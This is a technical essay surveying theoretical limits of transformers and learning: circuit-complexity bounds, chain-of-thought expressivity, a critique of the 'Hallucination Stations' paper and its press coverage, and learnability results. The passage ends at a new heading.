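Following the cups means combining a sequence of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is NC1-complete, which means that a very simple procedure can turn any problem in NC1 into it. A TC0 circuit family that solved it would therefore give a way to solve every problem in NC1 within TC0, and the two classes would be equal. Since a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can only solve problems in TC0, it cannot follow the cups through every number of swaps unless TC0 equals NC1.

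Barrington's theorem is about the whole arrangement, but tracking a single ball is no easier. Five copies of a circuit that tracks a single ball, one for each starting position, would give the whole arrangement without any extra depth.

The number five matters because the permutations of five objects cannot be split up completely into stages that each only involve counting in a cycle, as parity does. The 24 permutations of four objects can be split into a few such stages. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) gives a construction that adds about three layers for each stage, so the number of layers does not depend on the number of swaps, although the layers have to become wider.

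For any fixed number of swaps, a deep enough transformer can still track five cups by combining neighbouring swaps into blocks, as the networks of Li, Guo and Andreas did. For example, if the swaps are 1 with 3, 3 with 5, 2 with 4, and 1 with 2, a network can combine the first two into one permutation while it combines the last two into another, and then combine the results.

| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
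|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after the first two swaps | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Effect of the last two swaps alone | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Position after all four swaps | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For example, a ball that starts at position 5 moves to position 3 in the first pair of swaps and stays there in the second. Four swaps take two rounds of combining. With 1,000 swaps, the first round leaves 500 permutations, the second leaves 250, and the tenth leaves one. A million swaps take 20 rounds. Combining two permutations takes one lookup in a 120 × 120 table, so a few layers are enough for each round.

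Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how long an input a transformer with a given number of layers can handle. Their result covers all regular languages, which are the problems that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking the cups is one example, with the 120 possible arrangements as the states. A 32-layer transformer, the size of some small open models, can handle sequences of up to 107 symbols, and an 80-layer one can handle about 440,000. These figures imply four more layers for each doubling of the length, so 1,000 swaps would take about 45 layers if each swap counted as one symbol. A more efficient design might need fewer, because these lengths are known to be achievable but may not be the maximum.

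The calculation uses an idealised form of attention and numerical precision that grows logarithmically with the length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a similar construction for soft attention and low precision, but the network's width grows slightly with the length instead.

Training may not find such weights. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, though, the depth networks needed to learn hard regular languages grew roughly with the logarithm of the input length, as the theory predicts.

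### Bounds that need no conjecture

The result about the cups depends on an unproven statement about TC0 and NC1. Most of the other limits in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* also depend on unproven statements. For example, if TC0 does not contain all problems solvable in polynomial time, a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Satisfiability is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A transformer cannot solve it in one pass if TC0 is different from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has proved either condition.

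Other researchers avoid such conjectures by counting how much information can move from one part of the text to another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) does this for a single layer. Suppose a text lists the birthplaces of n women, then lists the mothers of n people, and then asks where one person's mother was born. A single layer cannot first find the mother and then look up her birthplace, so the final token has to receive enough information about the birthplaces to answer for any of the women. If there are n possible birthplaces, the list has n^n possible versions, and it takes n log n bits to tell them apart. If the layer passes on fewer bits, the final token will receive the same information from two versions of the list. The model will then give the same answer for both, which will be wrong for at least one of them when the question is about a woman whose birthplace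 differs between the two.

The number of bits depends on the number of attention heads H (attention mechanisms working side by side), the size d of the vector each head handles, and the number of bits p used to store each number. The layer must fail if H(d + 1)p is less than n log n. With 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, H(d + 1)p is 66,048, so the layer must fail once the lists have more than about 5,300 entries. Lists of that length are realistic, but real models have dozens of layers, and a second layer could look up the birthplace after the first had found the mother.

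Chen and colleagues extended the argument to any fixed number of layers L. Their theorem covers decoders, which are transformers in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Almost all current language models are decoders. The task is to apply L functions in sequence, each to the result of the one before. The input gives the functions as tables in reverse order, starting with the function to apply last, which has the longest table.

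The proof treats the transformer as a row of players, each holding one part of the text, and each layer as one round of messages. Players can collect information from earlier players, but the earlier players do not remember what the later ones asked. The player holding the last function therefore never learns which entry in that function's table will matter. After each round, Chen and colleagues identify a large set of possible tables for the remaining functions that would all have produced the same messages. After L rounds, the final player has received the same messages for two versions of the last function that require different answers.

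A small transformer with just one more layer, L + 1 in total, can do the same task. The proof of the theorem does not depend on any unproven conjecture because it uses the fact that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. An encoder, where tokens can also receive information from later ones, can do the task with a number of layers proportional to log L. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable bound for encoders would solve a long-standing problem about circuits.

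Their theorem does not settle the case of the cups, because the tables of their functions get longer as the text grows, while the number of cups stays at five. The theorem also applies only to extremely long texts, because failure is guaranteed only when H × d × p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)). With two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so a model with an H × d × p of 57,344 would need a text of about 10^1218 tokens before the theorem applied. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that the text would have to be about 10^(10^34) tokens long for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with the same H × d × p and 28 layers.

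### A test on ordinary benchmarks

Kurtulush nevertheless tested whether a similar bottleneck appears at ordinary lengths. He ran Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks, using 800 questions from each except HumanEval, which has 164. The models had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could write out their steps in up to 2,048 tokens in the other. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the three models.

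| Benchmark | Content | Direct answer (%) | With written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 13.8–39.9 | 73.6–93.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4.7–31.9 | 63.3–87.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | 68.8–82.0 | 71.3–84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science | 82.2–94.5 | 85.5–95.2 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 51.8–74.4 | 45.7–85.4 |

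Kurtulush registered his predictions in advance, although he had already seen some results for the smallest model. He expected written steps to help a great deal on the two mathematics benchmarks, where each step depends on the one before, and they raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. He expected them to make no difference or do harm on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which he classed as shallow, and they raised accuracy by 0 to 4.6 points. On HumanEval, they raised accuracy by 23.2 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 9.1 for Llama, but lowered it by 28.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Kurtulush does not explain the drop.

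Kurtulush also sorted the mathematics problems by the number of steps they require. When Qwen-2.5-32B answered MATH problems directly, its accuracy fell from 45.5 per cent on those with one equation to 15.4 per cent on those with seven or more. With written steps, its accuracy stayed between 82 and 89 per cent. On GSM8K, direct accuracy was about 54 per cent for problems of up to three steps, 18 per cent for four to six, and 7 per cent for the 14 problems with seven or more. Kurtulush reports the same pattern for HumanEval, but those figures are not reliable evidence, because his direct-answer results average about 16 per cent across the step groups and he gives 62.2 per cent for the whole benchmark.

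Memorised answers do not explain the gap in arithmetic, because written steps still raised accuracy by about 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers. But the steps also give a model far more computing time, and Kurtulush acknowledges that his experiment cannot separate this from the benefit of storing intermediate results. Problems with more steps may also be harder in other ways. The effect did not appear on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but this is hard to interpret because the models may have seen the questions in training.

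The results are good evidence that these models have trouble with several dependent steps when they must answer at once, but not that a circuit bound is the cause. Kurtulush classes GSM8K as "P-complete", meaning among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, but GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps. A constant-depth circuit can carry out eight arithmetic operations on numbers of ordinary size, and the smallest of the three models has 28 layers. Another set of weights might solve the same problems in one pass, so the failures may come from what the models learned rather than from limits in their design.

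### What a bound supports

If TC0 and NC1 differ, then every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision gives the wrong answer for some sequence of cup swaps when it has to answer in one pass. This result does not give the length of the shortest such sequence or the transformer's failure rate.

Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity at any scale. With soft attention and enough precision, two layers can compute it. Kurtulush cites Hahn's work as showing that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale", which is false without the hard-attention condition.

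The condition about length matters just as much, because every real model has a limited context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. The 80-layer construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* works for sequences of up to about 440,000 symbols, so no theorem can show that every idealised 80-layer transformer fails to follow five cups within such a window. A particular 80-layer model may still fail because of its weights, but showing that would require testing it or examining how it works.

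The bound also applies only to a single pass. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal state that their formal setup does not cover models that read their own earlier output, as they do when using a chain of thought.

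## What changes when a model can write out steps and use tools

When a model writes out its steps, each pass can use the results of earlier ones, so the fixed number of layers limits each pass but not the whole computation. The remaining limits depend on how many tokens the model may write and whether it can use tools.

### Why written steps add depth

Within one forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. Each layer can use the model's internal vectors for earlier tokens, but only those from the layer below, so a result from the top layer cannot re-enter at the bottom. Writing a token gets around this, because the top layer determines the token and the next pass takes it in at the first layer. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out a computation up to 32,000 layers deep.

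In the cup problem, a model can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a few layers are enough for each step, however many swaps there are. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports experiments on problems of this type. Small transformers trained from scratch were always right, whatever the input length, when they had their written steps, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased them. Open reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, also fell to the baseline without their steps. A chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

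Written steps come one after another, so they can be slow for work that could run in parallel. The circuit that finds the parity of 1,000 bits in ten rounds makes 999 pairwise combinations. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that a chain of thought can carry out such a computation one combination at a time, which here takes about 999 steps. A model with latent thought, which feeds its internal vectors back instead of words, could do it in about ten rounds if its vectors were large enough. So a bound on the number of written steps may not apply to a model that reasons without writing.

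### Steps and computing time

Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), related the number of tokens a model writes to the running time of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the head reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a new one and moves, following a fixed table of rules.

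TIME(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine can solve in at most a constant multiple of r(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. CoT(r(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing at most a constant multiple of r(n) tokens. The result, leaving out logarithmic factors on the right, is:

*TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME(r(n)² + n²)*

The left half means that a transformer that writes r tokens can do whatever a Turing machine can do in r steps. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The transformer has no tape, but it can work out the symbol under the head from these tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the method.

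1. Add up all the head movements so far to get the current position. If the head started at cell 0 and moved right, right and left, it is at cell 1.
2. Find the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that cell. Here this is the second step.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

The right half means that an ordinary computer can reproduce the transformer's work with little extra work of its own. To produce each token, the transformer attends to all the earlier ones, at most n + r of them. Processing the input and then producing r tokens this way takes time roughly proportional to r² + n². So if a problem needs far more time than n², the transformer must write at least around the square root of that time in tokens. For example, a problem that provably needs time n⁶ cannot have a chain of thought much shorter than n³ tokens.

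The relation assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of the total length and that attention averages only over the tokens with the highest score. The table combines this relation with other results for transformers with logarithmic precision in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Tokens the transformer may write | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
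| Proportional to n | All that take time n, and none that need much more than n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | All that some program can solve |

The second row shows no gain from a few steps because the model can write so few different chains. If it chooses between two tokens at each of log₂ n steps, there are only n possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel to find the one that the transformer would write, so it doesn't have to compute the steps in order. A few steps could still help a particular model on inputs of a particular length.

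If the number of steps grows as a power of n, a transformer can solve every system of linear equations, which it probably cannot do in one pass. *Rethinking the Unsolvable* (2025) explains that it still cannot go beyond polynomial time, because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that so many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

### More steps solve more problems

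Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. If t₂(n) grows faster than t₁(n) × log t₁(n), some yes-or-no problem is solvable in time t₂ but not in time t₁. For instance, some problems are solvable in time n³ but not in time n².

The proof adds a time limit to Turing's diagonal argument. The program D now runs P on P's own text until the limit and gives the opposite of P's answer, so no program that finishes within the limit solves the problem that D solves. Simulating P and counting its steps takes D only slightly longer than the limit. The problem is an artificial one about programs, and the proof does not show that any familiar task is hard.

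Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove a similar theorem for written steps. For any reasonable function r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, some problem can be solved with r(n)^(1+ε) written tokens but not with r(n). For example, some problem can be solved with n^1.01 tokens but not with n.

Le and colleagues start from Merrill and Sabharwal's relation between transformers and Turing machines, because a direct diagonal argument would need one transformer to take another's weights as input and simulate it, and there is no clean way to do that. A Turing machine can do in time r³ anything a transformer can do in r steps, and a transformer can do in r⁹ steps anything a Turing machine can do in time r⁹. By the time hierarchy theorem, a Turing machine can solve problems in time r⁹ that it cannot solve in time r³, so a transformer can solve more in r⁹ steps than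 in r steps. They then use padding, which means lengthening the input with meaningless symbols, to get from this very large gap to a small one.

Suppose transformers could solve in n steps every problem they can solve in n² steps. Take any problem that a transformer solves in n³ steps. Ignoring constant factors, the argument for an input of 100 tokens goes as follows.

1. Add 100^1.5 = 1,000 asterisks to the input, which brings its length to 1,100. The transformer can ignore them and still take 100³, or one million, steps. This is less than 1,100², so the padded problem needs no more than the square of its input length.
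2. By the supposition, another transformer solves the padded problem in a number of steps proportional to its length, here about 1,100.
3. Build a third transformer that receives the original 100 tokens, writes the 1,000 asterisks itself and then continues like the second one. It needs about 2,100 steps, well below 100² = 10,000.

So any problem solvable in n³ steps could also be solved in n² steps, and therefore in n steps. Repeating the argument extends this to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the separation already proved. Most of the paper's technical work is constructing transformers that ignore the asterisks or write the right number of them.

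Transformers that provably cannot solve a problem in n steps may therefore still be able to solve it in slightly more, and there is no number of steps beyond which adding more stops making new problems solvable. But the hierarchy, like the theorem it relies on, does not show that extra steps help with any particular task. Le and colleagues also leave open what happens when r is smaller than n, as when a model reads a long document and writes a short answer.

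### Unlimited steps and minimum numbers of steps

With no limit on the number of steps, transformers are Turing complete: for every Turing machine, there is a transformer that can simulate it. Early proofs needed numbers of unlimited precision, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report one from 2026 that uses soft attention and logarithmic precision. The transformer must write a special token to stop, because no general method can calculate in advance how many steps a program will take. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single transformer that can carry out any program, given a suitable prompt. For a program that takes t steps, the number of tokens the transformer writes grows no faster than t log t.

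This result refutes any claim that there is a computable function no transformer can compute, even with unlimited steps. It is much weaker evidence about what an actual model can do, because an actual model has a limited context window and weights that training had to find. A company that advertised its model as able to compute anything because transformers are Turing complete would be ignoring those limits.

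*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also proves how many steps transformers with hard attention need, at minimum, for a few tasks. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), parity, multiplication and finding the median each need a number of steps at least proportional to n. Finding out whether one point leads to another in a loop-free network of one-way links needs a number at least proportional to E log V, where E is the number of links and V the number of points. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of these minimums.

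With soft attention, parity does not require written steps. But Amiri and colleagues point out that transformers in practice often seem to need them for parity and multiplication, even though both are in TC0. The bounds for the weaker design may therefore be the better guide to trained models, but whether they are depends on how transformers learn.

### A theorem about AI agents

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim to prove that language models, and agents built on them, cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. An agent uses a language model to take actions, such as booking travel or running code, with little or no human supervision.

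The argument starts from the number of operations that attention requires. Comparing every token in a text with every other takes about N² × d operations, where N is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vector representing each one, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka measured Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt. For 17 tokens and this model's vectors of 3,072 numbers, N² × d is less than 900,000, so almost all of those operations come from other parts of the model. The formula is a guide to how the number of operations grows when texts are very long.

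According to their theorem, a language model or an agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate" in its response to a prompt of N tokens if the prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n, the size of the task, is smaller than N. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident. In a one-paragraph proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem, according to which some problems need more time than others, and conclude that models will fail at every task that needs more than N² × d operations, including the examples in the paper.

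Those examples include multiplying two n × n matrices, listing every string of k tokens from a set of n, and checking that a route through several cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka also conclude that one agent cannot reliably check another's work, because checking is often at least as hard as the task.

### Where the proof fails

The conclusion does not follow even if the model may write only one token. Since n is smaller than N, a task of n³ operations can exceed the threshold of N² × d only when N is larger than d. With vectors of 3,072 numbers (d = 3,072), the task cannot exceed the threshold in any prompt of up to 3,072 tokens. Web Directions quotes the theorem with N³ in place of n³ and with the condition d < N. Neither is in the paper's theorem, but these changes would repair this step.

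Matrix multiplication falls below the threshold at every size. Two n × n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least about 2n² tokens. By Sikka and Sikka's formula, the model then performs about 4n⁴ × d operations, which is more than n³.

A more basic problem is that N² × d is the amount of computation for one generated token. Sikka and Sikka say each token comes from a separate calculation, but they count only one calculation in their proof. Listing every string of ten tokens from a set of two means writing 1,024 strings, or 10,240 tokens, so the model runs 10,240 forward passes. The computation grows with the list. A model may still run out of space or make a mistake, but the proof doesn't cover either.

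There are n^k such strings, here 2^10 = 1,024, which can be calculated without listing them. Sikka and Sikka also claim that a model cannot give this number. They treat the running time of one slow method as the minimum for the task. Their other examples have the same problem. The usual way of multiplying matrices takes about n³ operations, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and later methods are faster in theory.

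They write that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest, without shortcuts or approximations, requires comparing it with all the other routes, about 6 × 10^16 of them. But the Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method from 1962, avoids this by storing the shortest way of visiting each subset of the cities and building longer routes from shorter ones. It needs about n² × 2^n steps for n cities, or 420 million for 20. The small Llama model performs about 260 times as many operations on a 17-token prompt.

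Checking an answer can also take much less computation than producing it. An agent can test whether C is the product of the n-by-n matrices A and B by choosing a random column x of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. The chance that a wrong C passes 20 such tests is less than one in a million. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in the 1970s, and one agent could use it to check another's multiplication.

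The time hierarchy theorem cannot fill these gaps, because it only guarantees that *some* problems need more than a given amount of time. Showing that a particular task is one of them takes a separate proof. Most theorists believe that no route-planning method is fast on every large case, but this depends on the unproven conjecture that some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time. If the conjecture is true, ordinary software and human planners face the same difficulty.

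Operation counts are also a poor guide to what a single pass can do. Following the cups through n swaps takes only about n look-ups, far fewer than N² × d, but a single pass probably cannot do it for every n. So a model may fail at a task well below Sikka and Sikka's threshold because it has too few layers, a possibility they do not consider.

The theorem mentions agents, but its proof counts only the operations inside the language model. An agent that has to multiply two large matrices can write a short program and have a computer run it, and the program can be the same length whatever the size of the matrices. For the route, it can call a program designed for such problems. A tool does not make an undecidable problem decidable, and the agent may still write the wrong program or misread the result.

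Merrill and Sabharwal's relation supports a more limited theorem of this kind. A transformer that writes r tokens and has no tools cannot solve a problem that needs much more time than r² + n², and the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such problems exist. This limit applies to one token budget at a time, and it means only that the transformer is wrong on some inputs.

### Reasoning models and combined systems

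Sikka and Sikka's intuition is that their theorem also applies to reasoning models, but they leave a rigorous analysis for later work. They give two reasons for this view and cite experiments by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on large puzzles.

The first argument that writing out steps leaves a model limited is that each step still gets the same limited amount of computation, and a step may need more. This would matter if a model had to take large steps, but the simulation of a Turing machine shows that a transformer can break any computation into steps small enough for a single pass.

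Their other reason, that models cannot write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks, is much stronger. A model with a context window of 256,000 tokens cannot write out a million steps in it, even if a theorem shows that a model with unlimited steps could do the task. But this limit depends on the token budget, so a claim based on it should state that budget. The limit also matters less when a tool does the long part of the computation.

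The paper then concedes that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and mentions combined systems and more rigorous components as ways around the limits. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem, because several models working together, or a model connected to a program that checks its answers, would normally count as an agent based on a language model.

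### From theorem to headline

The paper attracted little attention until the magazine *Wired* reported on it in January 2026. *Wired* wrote in its subheading, as reproduced in Global Digital Times' *The Math on AI Agents Doesn’t Add Up*, that a paper "suggests AI agents are mathematically doomed to fail" and that the industry disagrees. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, a follow-up on the website Futurism, Landymore left out "suggests" and widened the claim to useful work in general. Landymore also described the complexity at which models fail as "pretty low", which the paper does not establish.

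| Stage | Systems | What they cannot do | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time hierarchy theorem | Every program | Solve some specially constructed problem on every input | A fixed time limit |
| What the relation between steps and time supports | Transformers | Solve some problem on every input | r written tokens, no tools |
| Sikka and Sikka's theorem | Language models and agents based on them | Respond to tasks of complexity n³ or higher without hallucinating | Not stated |
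| Landymore's headline | AI agents | Functional work | Not stated |

Vishal Sikka told *Wired* that "there is no way they can be reliable", referring to the agents, but also that developers can "build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Landymore's article quotes both comments, the first directly under the headline and the second at the end.

Web Directions sees a pattern in such cases, where a careful paper states its assumptions and its popularisers omit them. Its clearest example is a paper by Hector Zenil on models that train on their own output. Zenil proves that such a model deteriorates if the share of fresh data from outside shrinks towards zero. He writes that the result does not cover every form of self-improvement, or any system with a steady external signal, such as one from a program that checks proofs. A blog post then presented the paper as a proof that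 AI cannot improve itself.

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka include agents in their theorem without accounting for the number of tokens written or the use of tools. Even a word-for-word report of the theorem would therefore claim more than the proof supports. Web Directions is too generous when it treats the paper as another careful original and its proof as sound for a single pass.

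## What can be computed but not learned from data

Even when a network could do a task with the right weights, training has to find those weights from examples in a reasonable time, and this can be impossible in practice.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that finding a neural network's weights can be hard even when the network has only three units, two of which feed into the third. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Given a list of inputs with their correct outputs, deciding whether any weights reproduce the whole list is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) stresses that this is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the training problems people meet in practice are hard. The theorem also assumes a fixed network, so it does not rule out training a larger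 one on the same list.

### Valiant's definition of learnability

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the definition of learnability that most later theory builds on. A class of functions is learnable if a single algorithm works for every function f in the class and every probability distribution over the inputs. The algorithm receives random inputs x from the distribution, each with the correct output f(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a program whose chance of being wrong on a new input from the same distribution is at most ε. The algorithm's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, 1/δ, the input length and the size of f.

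A short calculation shows that the number of examples is often not the main obstacle. Suppose a learner chooses among N candidate programs, one of which is correct, and picks any candidate that fits all m examples. A candidate with an error rate above ε fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate fits is therefore below N × e^(−εm), and this is at most δ if

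*m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.*

A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. With ε and δ both at 0.01, about 1.1 billion examples are enough to pick out a good one. Collecting that much data is feasible, but there are far too many settings to try one at a time. The data can contain all the information needed to find a good setting even when the computation needed to extract it is infeasible.

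The definition applies to classes of functions because learning a single fixed function is trivial. An algorithm can ignore the examples and output a program for that function.

### Random functions, hidden parities and ciphers

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that all learners are equally good on average if every function is equally likely. For example, a yes-or-no function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If a learner has seen the correct answers for a million of them, the functions that fit these answers include every possible combination of answers for the other 48,576. For each of those remaining inputs, exactly half of these functions give "yes", so the learner is right half the time on average, whatever it predicts.

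Almost none of these functions resemble anything people want a machine to learn. There are 2^1,048,576 of them but fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits, so those programs can compute fewer than one in every 2^48,576 of the functions. The rest are close to tables of coin flips. The theorems still establish that a successful learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some ways of generalising over others. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. This helps with photographs, because whatever the network learns about edges in one corner also applies in the others, but it doesn't help with coin flips.

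Parity is a simple function that is hard for one kind of learner to learn. The learner has to predict the label of each random row of n bits, which is the parity of the bits in a secret subset of positions. Michael Kearns proved in 1993 that no statistical-query learner can do this efficiently. Such a learner requests averages over the data, such as how often bit 7 matches the label, instead of seeing individual examples, and the answers may be off by a small amount τ.

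These averages contain almost no information about the secret subset, because any two parities agree on exactly half of all rows. For any one query, at most 1/τ² possible subsets would give an average that differs by more than τ from the average for random labels. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query can therefore rule out at most a million of the 1.3 × 10^30 subsets, so the learner may need about 10^24 queries.

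A learner that sees the examples themselves needs only slightly more than 100 of them. Each example is a linear equation about which positions are in the subset, and the learner can solve the equations by the elimination method taught at school, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Kearns's result is still relevant to neural networks because gradient descent, the usual way of training them, adjusts the weights using averages over batches of examples, although a small batch can reveal more than a statistical query does. A statistical-query learner can also succeed if it knows that the subset contains just three of the 100 positions, because it can check the 161,700 candidates one by one. The parity of the whole row involves no secret subset, so the theorem does not explain why trained transformers often seem to need written steps to compute it.

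If a cipher is secure, no efficient learner can learn it from examples. The encryption standard AES uses a secret key of 128 bits to turn one block of 128 bits into another. A small circuit can do this for any key, and two input-output pairs are almost always enough to determine which key produced them. But no known method finds the key much faster than trying all 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. A learner that could predict even one output bit noticeably better than by guessing would reveal a weakness in the cipher. Kearns and Valiant used this connection between learning and breaking ciphers to prove that some classes of functions are at least as hard to learn as certain cryptographic problems, including factoring large numbers, are to solve. One of these classes is TC0 circuits, which are simple neural networks. If those problems are hard, such networks can represent functions that no efficient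 method can learn from examples.

| Result | Learners covered | Functions and data | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | All, even with unlimited time | Every function equally likely, tested on unseen inputs | None |
| Hidden parity | Those that receive only approximate averages | Secret subset, uniformly random inputs | None |
| Ciphers | All that run in polynomial time | Secret random key, usually random inputs or inputs the learner chooses | The cipher is secure |

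### A lower bound on errors

Ordinary text rarely depends on a secret key, but it contains many facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a language model makes errors, with such facts as a central case. As an example, they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

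The proof compares generating an answer with judging one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers, as frequent as they are in the training text, and half are errors, all equally likely. A language model can serve as a judge by accepting every answer to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Leaving prompts aside, the bound is

*error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,*

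where the misclassification rate is the share of test items the judge gets wrong and |V| is the number of valid answers. Here δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and how often those answers occur in the training text.

If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. If the judge rejects a valid answer, the model gives that answer too little probability, and in a calibrated model most of the missing probability has to go to errors. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, so that one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. It can do no better than spread its probability evenly, so the judge rejects every date and misclassifies half the items. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 99.7 per cent.

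For a large collection of such facts, the bound is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. This share is a standard statistical estimate of how much of the collection is missing from the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

This result concerns how often errors occur, unlike the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues. It holds even if the training text contains no errors, and it depends on calibration but not on transformers or next-word prediction. A system that answers from a checked list of facts and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because the training text rarely contains that phrase in place of a fact. The theorem therefore explains why models trained to imitate text make errors, but it does not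 show that every AI system must.

An earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala is also limited because, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, it has no independent notion of truth. In this framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

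### Learning how a system changes over time

More data would eventually supply the missing birthdays, but in some problems even unlimited data is not enough. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2026) proves this for systems that change over time according to an unknown rule.

If the rule F takes the system from state x to state F(x), and g is a measurement such as temperature, the measurement one step later is g(F(x)). The Koopman operator turns the function g(x) into g(F(x)). It is linear even when F is not, so its eigenvalues can separate complicated behaviour into simple components. At each step, a component with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λ, so it stays constant if λ = 1 and dies away if |λ| < 1. Complex eigenvalues correspond to oscillations.

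Colbrook and colleagues construct adversarial systems by changing a system's behaviour in ways consistent with the data an algorithm has seen. They show that for some well-studied classes of systems, no algorithm can guarantee more than a 50 per cent chance of finding the right answer, even if it makes random choices and has unlimited data.

Some problems are difficult partly because they require different kinds of data in a particular order. A researcher can estimate the average energy of a suitable oscillating system just by continuing to measure it. But to find which regions of a system's states remain separate in the long run, the researcher has to average one set of measurements over an unlimited time before extending the set. In practice the researcher has to stop averaging at some point, and cannot tell from the data when it is safe to stop. A single sequence of ever larger data sets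 therefore cannot guarantee success.

Colbrook and colleagues also give algorithms that provably converge, with error bounds, under conditions that many physical systems meet. They applied the method to Arctic sea ice records from 1979 to 2021 and identified 17 reliable eigenvalues among many spurious ones. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of leading physical and deep-learning models.

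The University of Cambridge announced that even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve some problems, "no matter how much data it's given". This is correct if one method has to work for every system in the class, but it does not mean that any particular system is unlearnable. Colbrook and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity of chaotic systems to small changes may help explain hallucinations. This is a conjecture, because their theorems are about Koopman operators rather than language models.

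### A claimed proof about human-level AI

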